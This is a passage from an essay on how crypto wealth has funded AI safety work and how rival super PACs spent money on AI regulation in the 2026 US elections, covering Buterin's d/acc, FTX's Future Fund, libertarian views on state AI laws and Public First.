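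That is four times the $125 million that Leading the Future planned to spend in 2026. But it is weaker evidence of crypto investors' sympathies than its size suggests, because strangers had sent Buterin the coins without asking him, he thought most of them couldn't be sold, and FLI in 2021 also worked on nuclear weapons and biological risks.

### d/acc

Buterin's essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) appeared six weeks after Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has mostly made life better, but argued that each new tool also makes it easier either to attack people or to protect them. People can live safely without a powerful ruler where defence is easy, as in the Swiss mountains, but where attack is easy they must accept either the danger or a government that watches everyone. He therefore wanted to speed up defensive technology, such as secure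 software, vaccines and cleaner indoor air. He called this "d/acc", a play on e/acc in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

Superintelligent AI is a hard case for this argument, because defences might not keep up with it. Buterin put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at about 10%. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025) he suggested starting with legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI and, if that was not enough, giving governments the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use each week. These bodies could only approve all the chips or none, so no country or company could exempt itself. These controls would be far stricter than those in any American AI safety bill so far.

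In March 2026 Buterin nevertheless said he was no longer closely aligned with FLI. He complained that it had moved from a broad agenda on existential risk to cultural and political advocacy (BingX, *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*). He thought safeguards built into AI models and gene-synthesis machines were too fragile. He also warned that centralised safety policies and large-scale lobbying could increase tension between countries (MEXC).

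Buterin is right that safeguards in open models are fragile. But defence may not be able to replace rules, because the same AI model can help one person fix a software flaw and another exploit it. Anthropic (2026) dealt with this by giving Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws, to selected cyber defenders first. This gave defence the head start Buterin wants, but only because one company controlled access to the model, which is the kind of centralisation he distrusts. Laws like California's SB 53 fit d/acc better than he might expect, since people preparing defences need to know what new models can do.

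### Tallinn, McCaleb and Larsen

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded FLI and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. For several years he also tied his charitable giving to the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, promising to fund grants each year worth at least 20,000 times its lowest price that year. In 2023 the lowest price was about $1,190, so his minimum was $23.8 million. By his own account he funded $44 million of grants that year, largely for work on AI and other existential risks. Tallinn had become worried about AI by 2009, when bitcoin was a few months old and worthless, and crypto later gave him more money to spend on that concern.

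During the crypto boom in the spring of 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, received about $15.6 million in tokens from an anonymous investor and $4.4 million in ether from Buterin. The crypto and AI safety communities also have common origins. In the 1990s the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would transform human life, included Hal Finney, who later received the first bitcoin payment, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute. The first work cited in Bitcoin's founding paper is a proposal for electronic money by Wei Dai, who later wrote about the dangers of AI for many years.

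Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the payment networks Ripple and, later, Stellar, is harder to assign to one side. He funds the Navigation Fund, which includes AI safety among its causes, but his Astera Institute also does research aimed at building AI that works more like a brain.

Larsen's gifts are better documented. His $3.5 million for Bores went to the super PAC You Can Push Back in April 2026, according to Follow the Crypto's *Chris Larsen*. That page also lists $3,300 for the campaign of Maxine Waters, one of the crypto industry's main critics in the House. Citation Needed's *Chris Larsen* puts his political giving for the 2026 elections at $8.2 million, nearly all of it to Democrats. But his company, Ripple, remained a major donor to Fairshake, and political gifts linked to Ripple, including his own, came to $55.1 million (Citation Needed).

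Jacob Eliosoff runs the crypto investment fund Calibrated Markets and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. After he saw Leading the Future raising money, he began giving to candidates of both parties who took AI risk seriously. According to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), he did not want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had too much influence on most candidates' positions.

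### What FTX paid for

The best-known crypto donor to AI safety was Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX. His foundation opened the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its own update. AI accounted for 76 of the grants and investments but only $20 million, or 15% of the money. The fund put more into building up the effective altruism movement ($34 million) and preventing biological catastrophes ($30 million).

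More than 100 outside advisers had their own budgets to distribute, and they chose 60 of the 76 AI projects. The largest AI grant the fund described was $5 million to Ought, which was developing a research assistant based on a language model. A mathematician at Cornell received $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, and many students got a few thousand dollars each for a summer of research. Only a small part of the money went to work related to legislation, such as $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for policy work on AI and skilled immigration.

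FTX and its trading firm put far more into Anthropic, investing about $500 million in the spring of 2022. The bankruptcy estate later sold the shares for around $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

When FTX collapsed that November, the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Some researchers lost income they had counted on, and others worried that the estate would demand back money they had already spent. Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the movement, agreed to return $26.8 million.

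People close to the AI safety movement first tried heavy election spending a year before Fairshake existed, and they used crypto money. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running for Congress in Oregon, mostly in the name of preventing pandemics. Flynn lost his primary. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks FTX's fall destroyed this new political network and "poisoned the well for future efforts".

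### Bankman-Fried's name as an argument

Opponents of AI safety bills have used that history ever since. The libertarian magazine Reason cited Bankman-Fried when it attacked SB 1047 and a federal bill by the Center for AI Policy. It wrote that he "claimed his cryptocurrency scams" were a scheme to fund effective altruism. This is wrong, because he denied defrauding anyone at his trial. The newsletter From the New World wrote that billionaires like Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had heavily backed the AI safety movement. In November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said the same two men had funded. The Future Fund's AI grants up to June 2022 amount to 2% of that sum.

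In March 2026, Leading the Future's committee Think Big distributed election leaflets in Manhattan claiming that Bankman-Fried's associates were supporting Bores. Grigera Naón wrote in *The Industry That Shared SBF’s Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* (2026) that several people in the AI industry's own political campaign had moved in overlapping donor circles in 2022.

The attacks have some basis in fact. The Center for AI Safety, which sponsored SB 1047, received $6.5 million from FTX's foundation in 2022, according to the bankruptcy estate, and people judging a bill can fairly ask who funded its sponsors. But FTX's money had stopped fifteen months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. The source of a test's funding also does not change whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

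The FTX scandal raises a fair doubt about effective altruists' judgement. Prominent members of the movement praised Bankman-Fried and took his money without discovering the fraud, and people from the same circles now ask legislators to trust their forecasts about AI. Legislators would be sensible to look for evidence from outside that group. The same doubt should apply to AI companies, though. FTX's customers relied on its founder's assurances about where their money was, and AI safety laws exist partly so that the public doesn't have to rely on developers' assurances about their models. FTX is also an odd example to use against regulation, because it was a crypto company that grew quickly with little supervision.

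### Libertarians who accept AI rules

Libertarian theory can allow safety laws. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state, includes a chapter on acts that might injure people who never agreed to the risk. Nozick thought a community could forbid some of these acts if it compensated the people the ban disadvantaged. A libertarian who thinks frontier models could kill thousands of strangers can therefore support limits on them without giving up their other libertarian views.

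Zvi Mowshowitz reached roughly that position. He opposes much other regulation and founded Balsa Research, which campaigns to repeal the Jones Act, a 1920 law that restricts shipping between American ports. Yet he supported the bill in his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024). Alexander owns crypto and calls the Biden administration's policy towards it "arbitrary and punitive", largely the same complaint that a16z makes, but he still asked his readers to donate to Bores. Both writers thought the possible harm from AI was so much greater that bad regulation in other fields was no reason to leave AI unregulated.

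Some fear a monopoly on AI more than they fear regulation. While writing his 2023 essay, Buterin ran nine social media polls asking whether people would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years or let a single group control it. The group varied between polls and could be a company, a government or an international body. Most respondents chose the delay in every poll. His followers are not a random sample, but they include many people one would expect to oppose any delay.

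Libertarians who oppose federal preemption, the overriding of state law, are harder to find, even though many libertarians want power kept close to the people it affects. The closest example is Jim Harper, who once worked for the Bitcoin Foundation and was at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, when he spoke to a House task force on AI. In *AI Regulation, Preemption, and Democracy*, Harper (2024) called local government "superior in democratic terms" and said he had openly doubted that Congress should take privacy law away from the states. He reasoned that privacy rules reflect people's values, which differ from place to place.

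Harper would not extend this to AI, which he sees as a set of tools. He leaned towards stopping states from regulating AI as such, but he also wanted Congress to hold back and leave harms to ordinary state law on contracts and injuries, which applies to AI as it does to "an old lawnmower". When asked whether Congress should override the states, he answered, "Hello from the mushy middle." His approach would preserve the role of state courts while reducing the power of state legislatures. It would also rule out SB 53, because that law's duty to publish safety plans applies before any injury and only to AI developers.

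The Reason Foundation argued that a federal moratorium on state rules for AI models was consistent with federalism because it protected trade between states. When a draft of Trump's order against state AI laws leaked in November 2025, the federalism objections came from Republican lawmakers, Reason (2025) reported.

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, made an argument that libertarians could have made. He wrote in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent states try out ideas that a single regulator would never think of. He wanted Congress to set minimum rules for existential safety and national security, and to let states go further. The economist Friedrich Hayek defended competition on similar grounds, arguing that nobody knows the best answer beforehand and rivals discover it by trying. Free-market groups that apply Hayek's reasoning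 to companies but not to states need to explain the difference. They could say that a customer can leave a bad company, while a developer that sells nationwide has to obey every state's laws. That is a reasonable answer where state laws conflict, but the frontier safety laws of California and New York are mostly the same.

### Public First

In the autumn of 2025 the AI policy researcher Daniel Eth warned that, unless something changed, Leading the Future would give the AI industry the dominance over Congress that he thought crypto had achieved. The rival network Public First formed in response. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, who planned to spend $50 million to $100 million on the 2026 elections.

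Its structure is much like Fairshake's, with a main super PAC working alongside Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Much of the money comes from a nonprofit called Public First Action, which does not have to disclose its donors.

Eth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, argued that the network could match its rival's influence with less money, because the first advertisements in a race make a candidate known and later ones add less. Most voters also wanted AI regulation. Eth reasoned that politicians may ignore those voters when rich donors are all on one side, but are free to agree with them when they can raise money from either side.

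The safety side ended up with at least as much money to spend as its opponents. Gage (2026, *The AI factions*) counted $44.4 million of election spending by super PACs that favour AI safety rules or attack the AI industry, against $27.9 million by the industry's defenders. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, around the time of Bores's defeat (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). On the other side, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI staff revolted, according to Curi.

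Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the main super PAC $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave over $2 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Much of the network's election money went into one race. Jobs and Democracy had spent $18.49 million by 1 December, including $15.03 million for Bores, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

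Two newer groups focused on defeating the industry's allies. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on technology workers and teachers' unions, raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and nonprofit by mid-October. Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, opposed six Republicans. All eleven candidates the two groups targeted in the general election lost, though Gage warns that most were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. Even *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, called AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

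### The same politics on both sides

Critics of money in politics see little difference between the camps. The Campaign Legal Center, for example, combines donations from Anthropic and a16z's founders in a single total. Citation Needed notes that some critics also suspect Anthropic of backing policies that would help its business.

The safety side has disclosed less about its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found in April 2026 that Public First Action had given super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it would not name, while Leading the Future's super PACs named all of theirs. The article presented this secrecy as ironic because Public First Action's first policy priority is "Accountability and Transparency". Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who had openly given $500,000, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Transformer's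 tracker now shows about $15.4 million going from Public First Action to Jobs and Democracy alone.

None of that money can be Anthropic's if the nonprofit kept to the company's terms, which forbid using either gift to influence an election. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) was therefore inaccurate. But the restriction matters less than it seems, because when Anthropic pays for a group's public education work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

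Donors on the safety side say they are defending candidates the industry had threatened. Cohen and Eliosoff both said Leading the Future prompted them to give, and the order of events supports their account. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told the *New York Times* that the group was not trying to match its opponents "dollar for dollar", according to The Next Web (2026).

That defence applies better to the money spent supporting Bores than to Guardrails' attacks. The group says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", so that candidates are afraid to accept it. This is a threat much like Fairshake's, even if more voters agree with its purpose. One of its targets, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost his seat in November. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus's campaign committee had defended him, saying he had been fighting for AI safeguards.
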